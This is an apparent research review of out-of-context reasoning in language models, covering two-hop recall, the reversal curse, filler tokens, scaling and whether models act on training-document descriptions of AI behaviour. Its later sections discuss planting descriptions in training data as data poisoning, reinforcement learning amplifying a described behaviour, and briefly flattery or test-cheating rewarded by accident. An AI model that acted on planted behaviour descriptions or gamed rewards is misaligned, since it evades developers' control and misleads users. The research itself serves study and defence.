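In the training data that Balesni and colleagues wrote, the answer to the question about Russ's spouse reads "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing." A model needs only the fact about the marriage to write "Hay". That name is then in its context, and the model computes each later word in a new forward pass that starts at the first layer, so finding the birthplace is about as easy as answering "In which city was Hay born?"

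Writing out the intermediate answer avoids both of the problems that can stop a model from combining facts in a single pass. The second lookup starts again at the bottom layer, so it doesn't matter how late in the network the first one finishes. The form of the first result doesn't matter either. Balesni and colleagues point out that writing the bridge entity turns it from an output into an input, which is how the model learned to use it when it trained on Hay's birthplace.

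If q is the question, b the bridge entity and a the answer, then the chance of a correct written answer is roughly

P(b | q) × P(a | q, b)

If each lookup succeeds 99% of the time, the model answers about 98% of two-hop questions correctly.

The results with the invented couples fit this. All four models had stayed at chance on the held-out couples when answering immediately, but they reached high accuracy when they wrote out the steps. GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o mini. Balesni and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service may be the reason, since other researchers had found that GPT-4o generalised less well from new facts taught through it. The success with chain of thought also shows that the models had learned the facts flexibly enough to reason with them.

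Part of this success came from training on written-out answers about the 450 practice couples. When Balesni and colleagues removed these answers, Llama recalled the single facts as well as before but did much worse at two-hop questions with chain of thought. A likely reason is that a written-out answer gives the model feedback on each step. Its loss covers "Hay" as well as "Showing", whereas the loss on a direct answer covers only the city and doesn't depend on how the model arrived at it.

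Balesni and colleagues also tested 19 models on natural facts, with up to 1,500 questions each from Biran and colleagues' dataset. They counted only the questions for which a model knew both facts, and dropped those it could answer with part of the question missing. Many of the models scored zero in most categories of question when they answered immediately. With chain of thought, most had at least some success in half the categories or more. This is a large improvement, but a model can still know both facts, write out its reasoning and get the answer wrong.

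Newer models need written steps less often when the questions involve real-world facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of a new set of two-hop questions without written steps.

### Reverse questions with and without thinking

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that written reasoning also helps a great deal with reversal. The reason is less obvious than for multi-hop questions, because "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" has only one step and therefore no bridge entity to write down.

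The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson co-founded the band Love and Money. The article mentions the band first, so the forward question gives the band and asks for the bassist, and the reverse question does the opposite. Each question came in two wordings, and each wording also had a multiple-choice version with four options. An automated pipeline wrote the questions and used web searches to discard any with more than one right answer.

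The researchers also tested whether a model had stored each fact at all. They gave it the article up to the point where the second item appears, and asked it to continue the text or answer a question about what came next. If it could do either, they counted the fact as encoded.

The study tested 13 models from the Gemini, GPT and Gemma families, sampling eight answers to every question. A model passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were correct, and it counted as knowing a fact only if it passed all four open questions about that fact. "Thinking" here means either the reasoning that models such as GPT-5 are trained to produce before they answer or the ordinary chain of thought that the researchers requested from GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3.

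| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.5% | 14.6% |

The strongest models had encoded nearly all the facts but often couldn't produce them when asked, and reverse questions caused more of these failures than forward ones. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when asked forward questions and 74% when asked reverse ones. Every other model except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse on reverse questions. The pattern held when the researchers compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places, and when they included facts that a model had not encoded.

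In multiple-choice format, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on forward ones, and the other four did about equally well on both.

Thinking helped most on questions where recall was weakest. It added 19 percentage points to GPT-5's score on reverse questions and 12 to its score on forward ones, bringing the totals to about 93% and 95%. This shrank the gap from nine points to two. The totals slightly overstate GPT-5's performance with thinking on, because they include facts it recalled only with thinking off. The gap also narrowed in the other strong models, but not in the Gemma 3 models.

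The researchers considered three explanations for why thinking helps:

- **More varied answers.** If thinking makes a model's answers more varied, one of the eight is more likely to be right by luck. But luck wouldn't make a model right nearly every time, and the models trained to think did become more consistent. Gemma 3 became less consistent, so this explanation may be correct for Gemma.
- **Inference from other facts.** A model might work out the answer without having stored it. But in the models trained to think, thinking rescued 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded and didn't otherwise know, compared with at most 20% of those it hadn't encoded.
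- **Easier recall.** The model has stored the fact, and writing about the subject helps it to find it.

They favour the third explanation. They acknowledge that the difference between encoded and other facts doesn't rule out inference, since a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

### Thinking of candidates and checking them

There is a simple way for a model to answer a reverse question using only forward recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* uses the question of which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis. Suppose that a model has learned to get from Oasis to the Boardwalk but not from the Boardwalk to Oasis. It could reason as follows:

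1. The Boardwalk was a music club in Manchester, well known in the 1990s.
2. Famous bands from Manchester include the Stone Roses, Happy Mondays and Oasis.
3. Where did each of them play its first gig? For Oasis, the answer is the Boardwalk.
4. The answer is therefore Oasis.

The third step is a forward question, asked once for each band, so the model never has to recall a band from the name of the club. To know which bands to consider, it needs some other fact that it can recall from the club's name, in this case that the club was in Manchester.

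In effect, the model applies Bayes' rule to a short list of bands, combining how plausible each is as an answer with how strongly it leads to the Boardwalk.

The method succeeds with probability c × r, where c is the probability that the right candidate is on the list and r is the probability that the forward check works if it is. For a well-known band from a known city, c might be 0.8 and r might be 0.95, so the method would succeed 76% of the time. If nothing in the question points to the right name, c might be 0.01, and the method would succeed only 1% of the time even with perfect forward recall.

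The invented celebrities from the original reversal experiments are close to this second case. A model asked who directed "A Journey Through Time" can list directors, but nothing in the film's title would lead it to include Daphne Barrington. If the prompt already contains the right name, as a multiple-choice question does, c is 1.

The method also requires that the possible answers be few enough to list, as with the bands from one city or the well-known chatbots. But if the training text put the description first, the reverse question gives a name and asks for a description, and there are far too many possible descriptions to list.

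*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* did not test whether models reason in this way, but its results are what one would expect if they sometimes did. Checking candidates requires the forward fact, and thinking mostly helped models recall facts they had encoded. Checking candidates should also help more with reverse questions than with forward ones, as thinking did. But thinking must help in some other way too, because GPT-5 gained 12 points on forward questions, where there is no reversal to work around. In concurrent work that the paper cites, Gekhman and colleagues attribute such gains to the extra computation that thinking allows and to related facts that the model writes down first, which prime it to recall the answer.

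### Recall or storage?

The researchers conclude that models know the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure to recall the answer. They argue that a model that lacked the link between the two items should struggle with reverse questions in any format, but models do well on them when given answer options.

I don't think the evidence shows that the model has a link from each item to the other. In the multiple-choice tests of Lin and colleagues, a model can pick the right band from four using only the forward fact. A model that reasons in writing can do the same if it checks candidates. Success in either case shows only that the model has stored the fact and can reach it from one end.

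The test for whether a fact is encoded has the same limitation. It always gives the model the text leading up to the second item and asks for that item, so it tests only the forward direction. The test has no version for reverse questions because the surrounding text often contains the answer. A model described as having encoded a fact but being unable to recall it in reverse may therefore have stored the fact only in the forward direction.

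Another reason for caution is that a question in this study counts as reverse based on the word order in one Wikipedia article. Other web pages may well state the same fact the other way round, for example in a history of the Boardwalk that mentions Oasis. GPT-5 may have answered many of the reverse questions without thinking because it had read the facts in that order too. This would also explain why its gap was only nine points, when models trained on implanted facts in a single order score near zero in reverse. For some of the facts that GPT-5 recalled only with thinking, it may have had a weak reverse link that thinking helped it use.

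Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by implanting facts in a single order, and they found no sign of even a weak reverse link. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that models store the two directions separately, which also suggests that the reverse link is missing. So when a model has read a fact in only one order, it seems more accurate to say that the model never stored the reverse link but can sometimes reach the answer through the forward one.

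A direct test would train a reasoning model on facts stated in one order, let it think before answering the reverse questions, and vary how strongly each question hints at the right name. If thinking works by checking candidate names, accuracy should depend heavily on those hints. If the model has a hidden reverse link, thinking should help even without hints.

### Writing out the inferences before training

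A developer can also have a model do the reasoning before fine-tuning. Language models can reverse a fact almost perfectly when it is in the prompt, so Lampinen and colleagues had a model reverse the facts in the training data and added its output to that data. The fine-tuned model could then learn the conclusions directly instead of having to work them out when asked.

The researchers generated two kinds of additional text, both of which only stated what the original data already implied. For the first, they gave the model one statement at a time and asked it to rephrase and reverse each one. Given "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", it could write "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is Daphne Barrington". For the second, they put the whole training set in the prompt, pointed the model to one document and asked what followed from that document together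 with the others, which could produce conclusions that no single document contained.

With the generated text added, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored close to the maximum on reverse questions about the fictitious celebrities, about as well as when it had the whole dataset in its prompt. The added text also helped with reversed comparisons between nonsense things, syllogisms with premises like "All glon are yomp", and the invented hierarchy of categories.

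The generated sentences improve performance on reversals because they train the model on the prediction that ordinary training leaves out. Mechanically reversed text does the same, but a model that writes the reversals itself produces normal sentences, can change the relation where necessary, and can leave out reversals that would be false.

Combining facts this way is much harder on a large scale. A dataset of a million facts needs at most a million reversals, but it contains about 500 billion pairs, and almost none of them lead to a useful conclusion. Lampinen and colleagues could put all the relevant documents in one prompt because their datasets were small. A developer can't do this with trillions of tokens of pretraining text, so someone or something has to choose which documents to put together. The model will write down a conclusion about Russ and Showing only if the documents about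 his marriage and Hay's birthplace are in the same prompt, or if it happens to recall one while reading the other.

### Having a reason to recall the fact

A model has to recall the relevant fact before it can reason from it, whether it reasons before or after training. Most experiments make this easy. For example, a model can tell from the question "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" that it needs to find Russ's spouse and then that person's birthplace. Balesni and colleagues also told the models they tested to answer step by step and included 20 worked examples in the prompt, so the models had to carry out a plan without having to devise one.

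Models sometimes fail to recall a stored fact even when asked for it directly. For about 11% of the facts in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Gemini 3 Pro could supply the fact from the original article's text but couldn't reliably answer questions about it, with or without thinking. Obscure facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled only 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-visited pages, compared with 84.6% from the most-visited. Thinking reduced this difference but didn't remove it.

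The researchers note that a model would also have to detect that its first answer isn't good enough before it starts reasoning in writing. If it assigns high confidence to a wrong answer, nothing prompts it to reason further.

Many requests contain no hint that a stored fact is relevant. If someone asks which language Latent AI's assistant speaks, the question can prompt a model that writes out its steps to recall that the assistant is called Pangolin, and then that Pangolin answers in German. But if someone addresses the model as Latent AI's assistant and asks about the weather, it can answer without recalling the assistant's name or how it is supposed to behave, and its written reasoning may be only about the weather.

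## Do larger and newer models still have these limits?

Newer models answer many more two-hop questions about natural facts than GPT-4 did, and they show a smaller gap between forward and reverse questions. Tests with implanted facts have not shown similar progress. Models trained in the ordinary way on facts stated in one order have still scored near zero on clean reverse questions, and none has beaten chance at combining two implanted facts from separate documents without writing out the steps. But these tests used either older or fairly small models, so today's largest models might do better.

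### Size, text and computation

A new model usually differs from its predecessor in several ways. It may have more weights, have been trained on more text, and do more computation before answering. People call all of these "scale", but each can raise scores without the others.

More weights let a model store more facts. This raises its score on two-hop questions even if it gets no better at combining them, because

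two-hop score = P(knows both facts) × P(combines them | knows both)

Suppose a model can combine 30% of the pairs of facts it knows. If it knows 60% of single facts, and knowing one fact is independent of knowing the other, it scores 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 11%. A larger model that knows 90% of single facts scores about 24% with the same ability to combine them. The compositionality gap avoids this problem because it counts only the pairs in which the model knows both facts.

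It also matters whether the extra weights make a network deeper or wider. Extra layers give the second lookup more room to follow the first, while extra width lets the network do more within each layer. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) compared small models trained on logical deduction and found that closing the gap between immediate answers and written reasoning required more layers, not just more attention heads. Karmim and colleagues cite work from 2025 suggesting that extra capacity can even do harm by favouring memorised shortcuts over combining facts.

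Training on more text can shrink the reversal gap without changing how the model learns, because more facts will appear in both orders. Suppose 10% of the sentences that state a certain kind of fact put it in the reverse order. A fact that appears five times in the training text then has a 41% chance of appearing in reverse at least once (1 − 0.9⁵). With ten times as much text, the same fact might appear 50 times, which raises the chance to 99.5%. More text also contains more passages that put two facts together, or that use a fact as the second step of a chain.

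Size and text can also reinforce each other, since a larger model may pick up a reverse statement from fewer readings.

More computation before the answer can raise a model's score without changing its weights or training text. The model can do this by writing out a chain of thought, or without writing any steps. The extra computation can help it use links it has already stored, but can't store a link from B to A that training never created.

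### Why the reversal results don't form a trend

Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion weights. At every size, training on facts that gave the name before the description did not make the right name measurably more probable than a random one when the model was prompted with the description. In a later test on celebrities and their parents, GPT-4 could name the child from the parent in 33% of the pairs where it could name the parent from the child. GPT-5, without thinking, recalled 74% of the Wikipedia facts it had encoded when asked about them in reverse. These results come from different tests, so they don't by themselves show that the curse fades as models grow.

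These numbers measure different things, however. GPT-3 was trained on the invented facts in one order only, while GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have been trained on the natural facts in both. Web pages about a film star often mention the star's mother, but few pages start with the mother, so the imbalance between the two orders is probably greater for the celebrity questions than for the Wikipedia ones. GPT-5's answers were also scored more strictly than GPT-4's.

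Establishing a trend would require implanting the same facts in successive models. The closest evidence comes from Google's models. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored near zero on the invented celebrities, and Gemma 3 with four billion weights scored near zero on three sets of reversal questions. Both are much more recent than GPT-3, so several years of progress in training did not remove the failure by itself. GPT-3's results show that a large increase in size didn't remove it either. These experiments don't show whether a model that is both very large and recent would behave differently.

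Larger models may still have the reversal curse, because the loss from training on "A is B" doesn't reward a model of any size for producing A after B. A large enough model might learn from other facts that such facts can be reversed. The small model that Coda-Forno and colleagues trained from scratch did not learn this, even though it had seen almost all the other facts in both directions.

### Two-hop questions about natural facts

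The evidence of progress is much stronger for two-hop questions. Balesni and colleagues noted in 2024 that, on natural facts, the gap between answering immediately and answering after written reasoning "may be reducing with model scale". Ryan Greenblatt tested newer models in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (January 2026).

Greenblatt wrote a new set of questions about facts that models had already learned, and tried to exclude questions that a model could answer by a shortcut. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model has to recall that he died at 86 and that element 86 is radon, without writing out the steps. Some runs included the numbers from 1 to 300 before the answer as filler tokens, which have no bearing on the question.

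| Model | Two-hop | Three-hop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

All the models scored at or near chance on four-hop questions.

The improvement since GPT-4 is too large for filler tokens alone to explain. Better knowledge of the single facts is also unlikely to be the main cause, since Greenblatt chose facts that models know. The bridge in the Tesla question is a number, and the best models of 2024 scored only 5–7% on questions with a year as the bridge. The two sets of questions are too different to compare directly, but Gemini's 60% does show that having a number as the bridge no longer makes a question nearly impossible. Newer models are not always better, though, as Opus 4 outscored its successor, Opus 4.5.

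Adding a third hop cut Gemini's score from 60% to 34%, so it kept about 57% of its accuracy. If a fourth hop reduced accuracy by the same proportion, Gemini would score about 19%, but it fell to near chance. That looks more like a model running out of layers than like errors accumulating steadily, although the four-hop questions may also have been harder in other ways.

Greenblatt also cautions that Gemini 3 Pro's scores may be inaccurate. Users can't turn off the model's reasoning, so he wrote the start of its reply to make it answer immediately, and counted a response as wrong if any reasoning came back. This unusual way of using the model may have lowered its scores. There is also a small chance that Gemini sometimes reasoned without the service returning that reasoning, which would make its scores too high. Gemini's are the only high scores in the table. Without them, the best score is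 31%, still about three times GPT-4's.

A later forum post, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, suggests that the limit has since risen. It estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can manage roughly four or five hops without written reasoning when at least one hop requires a somewhat rare fact, compared with something like two or three for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The post offers these figures as a rough guide, and at least some of its examples are the author's favourites, so the figures aren't comparable with Greenblatt's percentages. Even so, going from near chance at four hops to regularly answering some four-hop questions within a year would be substantial progress.

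The post's author now favours the idea that looping greatly helps this kind of hidden reasoning, even when it adds little to the total depth of computation. A looped model gets several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers, and can pass back much more information than fits in one written token. The small experiments support this idea, since looped models beat ordinary ones that did the same amount of computation. If looping also explains why Astra does well, the gain comes from the network's design, and a larger model of the ordinary design wouldn't necessarily share it.

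### What filler tokens do

Counting to 300 helps a model recall how old Tesla was. This is surprising because these filler tokens are the same for every question, so they carry no information about the answer so far, unlike the tokens in a chain of thought.

Filler tokens give the model more places to compute. A transformer processes every token in its context, so 300 extra tokens add 300 hidden states at each layer, all of which the final token can read. But they don't make the network deeper. Information at a given layer can only move to higher layers, at the same token or a later one, so filler can't return a late result to an earlier layer as writing the result out does. Filler might instead let the model attempt the same lookup at many tokens in parallel, so that one attempt finishes early enough or produces a result in a usable form.

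*Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites work from 2023 which found that simply adding filler tokens did not improve accuracy, and could reduce it when the context was long. Models' ability to use filler tokens therefore seems to be new.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 frontier models on arithmetic and on counting variables in code. Adding filler tokens raised many of the models' scores, by up to 13 percentage points, but the size of the gain varied with the model, the task and the choice of filler. The researchers don't attribute the gain to extra computation alone, because added tokens also change positions and attention patterns. In one test the gain persisted when the filler tokens could not attend to the question, so the model can't have been using those tokens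 to work on it. Their tasks did not involve chaining facts, and Greenblatt's gains may have a different cause, but a higher score with filler doesn't prove that the model used the extra tokens to take another step.

### When only the size changes

The improvement from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro combines the effects of all the kinds of scale. Experiments that come closer to changing size alone have less encouraging results.

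Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested Llama 2 models of three sizes on 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To test the first step, identifying the singer, they replaced a different song with "Superstition" and checked whether the model's hidden state represented Stevie Wonder more strongly. To test the second step, using the singer to find the mother, they shifted the hidden state further towards Stevie Wonder and checked whether the model's prediction moved closer to its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The table gives the share of prompts for which each change had the expected effect, at the layer where that share was highest, and chance is 50%.

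| Step | 7 billion weights | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the singer | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| Using what it knows about the singer | 64% | 65% | 61% |

A model with ten times as many weights was better at working out who a prompt referred to, but on average no better at using the result. Success at this second step varied widely by type of prompt. On prompts about the founder of a person's university, for example, it worked more than 80% of the time at every model size.

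This fits the finding in small symbolic models that the second lookup is harder. It may also explain Press and colleagues' finding that larger models improved faster on single facts than on combinations of them. But the percentages record the direction of a change, not how often the model was right. The method also follows only one layer at a time and only the first token of each name, so Yang and colleagues think it may have missed some of the reasoning. The results come from three models in one family and do not show what happens in models with far more than 70 billion weights.

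Karmim and colleagues got a starker result when they trained models with 124, 354 and 774 million weights from scratch on the same biographies. The models correctly answered 93%, 94% and 94% of questions about single facts, but only 1% of two-hop questions about people who had never appeared in text that combined facts. The models knew almost the same share of single facts, so differences in that knowledge can't distort this comparison, as they can most comparisons between sizes. Too little training can't easily explain the low two-hop scores either, since even the largest model was trained on about 3.5 times as much text as is usually considered optimal for its size.

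However, the models cover a narrow range of sizes, and even the largest is small. Karmim and colleagues reply that the models lack exposure, not capacity, and that "no amount of parameters supplies a missing training signal". They argue for this but do not measure it. Their argument seems strong for the second fact in a chain but weaker for the first, since Llama could use a new fact about Nadia Hassan-Virtanen without such exposure. They leave open whether long documents that happen to mention related facts could provide enough exposure.

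### The cost of each extra hop

Longer chains also need much more training data, at least in small models. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on facts about relationships between invented people, such as who is whose instructor, and on questions that chained two, three or four of these facts. They then tested the models on new combinations. The table shows the smallest number of training questions, among the amounts they tried, that gave over 80% accuracy. They tried only one amount for two-hop questions.

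| Chain | 250 people, 10 relations | 500 people, 20 relations |
|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Three hops | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Four hops | 80,000 | 2,000,000 |

The growth comes from the number of possible sequences of relations. With 20 relations, there are 400 possible two-step sequences and 160,000 four-step sequences. When the researchers allowed only one relation at each of the first two steps, 20,000 questions were enough to learn four-hop chains.

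Larger models did not need less data. On the smaller network of people, GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large required the same 20,000 three-hop and 80,000 four-hop questions as the smallest version. Starting from a pretrained GPT-2 didn't reduce the requirement either. Training on two-hop questions first, then three-hop and finally four-hop ones did reduce it. On the larger network, a model trained in this order needed 100,000 four-hop questions, a twentieth of the original number.

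More layers did help. Four-layer models reached 83% on four-hop questions and five-layer models 95%, while three-layer models reached only 38%. Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of layers L that a chain of k hops can require:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here p is the number of bits of precision, d is the width of the hidden state and H is the number of attention heads. The proof assumes that the pattern of attention doesn't depend on which person the question starts from. The bound shows that the required depth can grow in proportion to k, but it is too weak to be useful for short chains. For GPT-2 small at 16-bit precision, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the bound requires a second layer only when a chain has more than a million hops. The experiments are much better evidence that a few extra hops require extra layers.

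These data requirements don't carry over directly to frontier models. Ordinary text can't contain millions of four-hop questions about every kind of fact, yet Gemini 3 Pro answered a third of the three-hop questions correctly. Frontier models have probably learned a way of chaining facts that works across many relations, through greater depth, more varied text or both. This is consistent with the smaller experiments, because Yao and colleagues tested new combinations of facts that training questions had already combined in other ways. The training text of frontier models may likewise combine many of the facts they learn. An implanted fact won't have been combined with others in training unless the implanted text does so.

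### What is known about implanted facts

There is little evidence on how large models handle facts that appear only in a few planted documents, which is the case that matters for data poisoning. The four models that stayed at chance on the invented couples included GPT-4o, a frontier model in 2024, so this result is better evidence than anything from GPT-2. But OpenAI's fine-tuning service may have limited GPT-4o's performance, and the test included no model as capable as Gemini 3 Pro or Astra.

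Newer models are most likely to have improved at combining one implanted fact with one natural fact. Llama 3 8B did this about 20% of the time when the implanted fact came first, and Greenblatt's results suggest that newer models are better at using natural facts as second steps. There is no comparable result for models of any size when the implanted fact comes second, as it does when a document describes a new behaviour of an existing AI.

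Researchers could settle most of this with an experiment on harmless facts about chatbots like Pangolin. They would continue pretraining a family of models that differ in size but were trained on the same text, giving each model the same invented documents. They would assign facts at random to the following conditions, so that no condition had easier facts than another.

| Training text | Question |
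|---|---|
| A fact in one order | Reverse |
| A fact in both orders | Reverse |
| Two implanted facts in separate documents | Two-hop |
| A natural fact, then an implanted one | Two-hop |
| The same, with the implanted fact also used as a second step in other examples | Two-hop |

Researchers would train every model until all of them recalled the single facts equally well, then test each one with immediate answers, with filler tokens and with chain of thought. They should also compare the probabilities of correct and shuffled answers to detect weak learning. With 1,000 questions and a 1% chance of guessing right, even a true accuracy of 3% would be clearly distinguishable from chance. Testing a looped model of matching depth would show whether the network's design matters more than its size.

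If reverse accuracy stays at chance at every model size for facts that appear in one order, but rises with size for facts that appear in both, then the smaller gap in recent models comes from their training text. If it rises with size even for facts that appear in one order, the explanation based on the training loss is incomplete, and the GPT-3 results no longer hold for large models. The two conditions with a natural fact as the first step would show whether a large model can use a new fact as the second step without practice. If it can, we could learn little about what documents containing a planted description do to a large model by checking a small model trained on them.

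## Do models act on what documents say about AI behaviour?

Models can act on a description of an AI that they have seen only in training. The effect was weak when researchers first measured it in 2023, and it appeared only if the training text paraphrased the description in many ways. By 2026, researchers could give a large model a new behaviour by training it on tens of thousands of generated documents. But in most of these successes, the prompt names the AI that the documents describe. The model then needs to recall only one fact, in the direction it learned it, so neither the reversal curse nor two-hop failure applies.

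### Seven invented chatbots

Pangolin is one of seven chatbots that Berglund and colleagues invented for *Taken out of context*. Aardvark responds to a country with its international calling code, Raccoon responds to an adjective with its opposite, and Quokka responds to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". Of the other three, one gives wrong answers, one picks out names, and one judges whether a text is positive or negative. The training documents described these tasks but never showed any of the seven chatbots doing them.

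The researchers first trained the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, on 300 copies of a single sentence about each chatbot. They then asked it 100 questions per chatbot, in prompts that named the chatbot but not its task. The model did the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. Five passes through the data worked worse than one, so a lack of repetition wasn't the problem.

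Replacing the copies with 300 paraphrases of each description, written by ChatGPT in a range of styles, raised accuracy to 17%. The paper leaves open why paraphrases help. A likely reason is that a model can fit copies of a sentence by memorising its words, but the paraphrases have little in common except the link between the chatbot and its task.

The researchers also added three other chatbots, with descriptions and 50 demonstrations each, so that the model could learn that a description predicts behaviour. These demonstrations raised the largest model's accuracy on the seven tested chatbots to 37%, but only when the training data also included paraphrases. The table shows results for training with both paraphrases and demonstrations, with scores for single tasks rounded to the nearest 10%.

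| GPT-3 version | All seven tasks | Quokka (fixed sentence) | Raccoon (opposites) | Aardvark (calling codes) | Pangolin (German) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Second smallest | 14% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Second largest | 29% | 90% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Largest | 37% | 100% | 70% | 60% | 0% |

Larger models did better on average, and the researchers found the same trend with a separate set of tasks. But results varied widely between tasks. Every version could often repeat Quokka's sentence, while none answered in German as Pangolin at a measurable rate with this prompt. A Llama model with seven billion weights answered in German 9% of the time.

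Larger models do better partly because they are better at the tasks themselves. A model that doesn't know Zimbabwe's calling code can't act as Aardvark, however well it remembers the description. When the researchers put the task description in the prompt, larger models again did better, and all the models did better than when they had to rely on training. Between the 6.7-billion-weight and 175-billion-weight versions of GPT-3, performance improved in both conditions, but it improved more when the description was in the prompt.

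Accuracy fell only modestly when the descriptions were mixed with ordinary web text that made up 80% of the training data. In real pretraining, documents about one invented chatbot would make up far less than 20%.

### Recalling a rule is easier than following it

When trained on enough paraphrases of a chatbot's description, even the smallest GPT-3 could state the chatbot's task almost perfectly when asked new questions, but it did the right task only about 10% of the time. Larger models needed fewer documents both to recall a description and to act on it, but the gap between recalling and acting remained. Asking a model what it has learned about an AI therefore overstates how far it will behave like that AI.

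Models can also learn which sources to believe. Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two conflicting descriptions of each of 60 chatbots, one attributed to "TechNews" and the other to "BusinessNews". For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained an unattributed description that agreed with one of the two outlets. The researchers varied how often these unattributed descriptions agreed with TechNews, then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots do.

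| How often TechNews was right in training | How often the model gave TechNews's answer |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

A planted description may therefore have little effect if the rest of the training text contradicts its source. But the experiment tested only recall. When the researchers tried a version in which the model had to behave as the more reliable source described, the early results were inconclusive.

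### When the prompt doesn't name the chatbot

A harder version of the test left the chatbot's name out of the prompt and identified it only by a description, such as "Latent's AI assistant" or an assistant with a 64k context window. Separate training documents linked these descriptions to the name Pangolin without mentioning the task, so the model had to combine two facts from different training documents.

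The best model, a Llama with 13 billion parameters, scored 9%. Scores were close to zero on almost every task except answering in German. With one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models answered most of the test questions in German, which Berglund and colleagues say requires out-of-context reasoning.

I find this less conclusive than they do. A model that had become more likely to write German in general would also do well on Pangolin's task and badly on the other six. Ruling this out would require counting how often the model replied in German when the prompt referred to the other chatbots. Without that count, the result is weak evidence that a model can combine two implanted facts, and it doesn't overturn the later failure with the invented couples.

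The reversal curse doesn't explain the low scores. One sample document recommends Pangolin to anyone who wants a 64k context window, so it gives the label before the name, which is the order the model needs. The model seems to have trouble combining the facts, or acting on the rule after finding it.

### The order of an instruction

Word order matters inside a rule as well. In the paper that named the reversal curse, Berglund and colleagues wrote 1,100 pairs of questions and answers. One pair, for example, matched a question about the model's favourite childhood book with "Charlotte's Web". They turned the pairs into instructions in two ways:

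- "Answer [question] with [answer]"
- "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]"

They trained separate Llama models on each version. The training data also included 1,000 of the questions with their answers, to help the models learn to carry out the instructions. The test used the other 100 questions, for which the training data contained only the instruction.

Models with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights all answered correctly more than 80% of the time when the instruction put the question before the answer. When the answer came first, they were correct less than 7% of the time, which the researchers attribute to chance. The 1,000 examples taught the models to follow only the instructions that put the question first.

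The training loss explains this the same way it explains the failure with facts. The result matters for rules about behaviour because English often puts the action before the condition, as in "Pangolin answers in German when the user mentions the weather". A model trained only on sentences of this form would get little training in producing "German" after a mention of the weather.

The result may not apply equally to every rule. These models had to learn over a thousand arbitrary pairings and reproduce each answer exactly. A rule with one condition and one familiar action might be easier to learn from other wording.

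### Rewarding a described behaviour

A behaviour learned from a description may affect later training even if it is too weak to notice. For example, reinforcement learning can't reward a model for replying in German if it never does so, but a description can make the first German reply likely enough to occur and be rewarded.

Berglund and colleagues tested this with the seven-billion-weight Llama. They trained one set of models on descriptions of ten chatbots and another on the same material without the descriptions of Pangolin. Then they asked all of the models, as Pangolin, to write one-sentence film reviews. The prompts were in English and didn't mention German, and the reward for a review y was

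R(y) = s(y) + 10 g(y)

where s(y) measures how positive the review is, from 0 to 1, and g(y) is 1 if it is in German and 0 otherwise.

The models that had not been trained on descriptions of Pangolin never found the larger reward. They wrote increasingly positive reviews, and their average reward levelled off at 0.94. After 500 training steps, the models that had been trained on the descriptions wrote in German 88% of the time and had an average reward of 9.16. The researchers ran each condition 50 times, and the two sets of training data differed by less than 10%, so this is strong evidence that the descriptions caused the difference.

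The behaviour can be very rare before reinforcement learning. The same models had also read that another chatbot, Narwhal, speaks Spanish, but at that stage they replied in Spanish as Narwhal only about 0.01% of the time. A test with 300 prompts would have only a 3% chance of catching even one such reply.

However, the researchers chose a reward that matched the description. An attacker who can only publish documents can't control what the developer rewards, so the result is most worrying for behaviours that ordinary training might reward by accident, such as flattery or cheating on a test.

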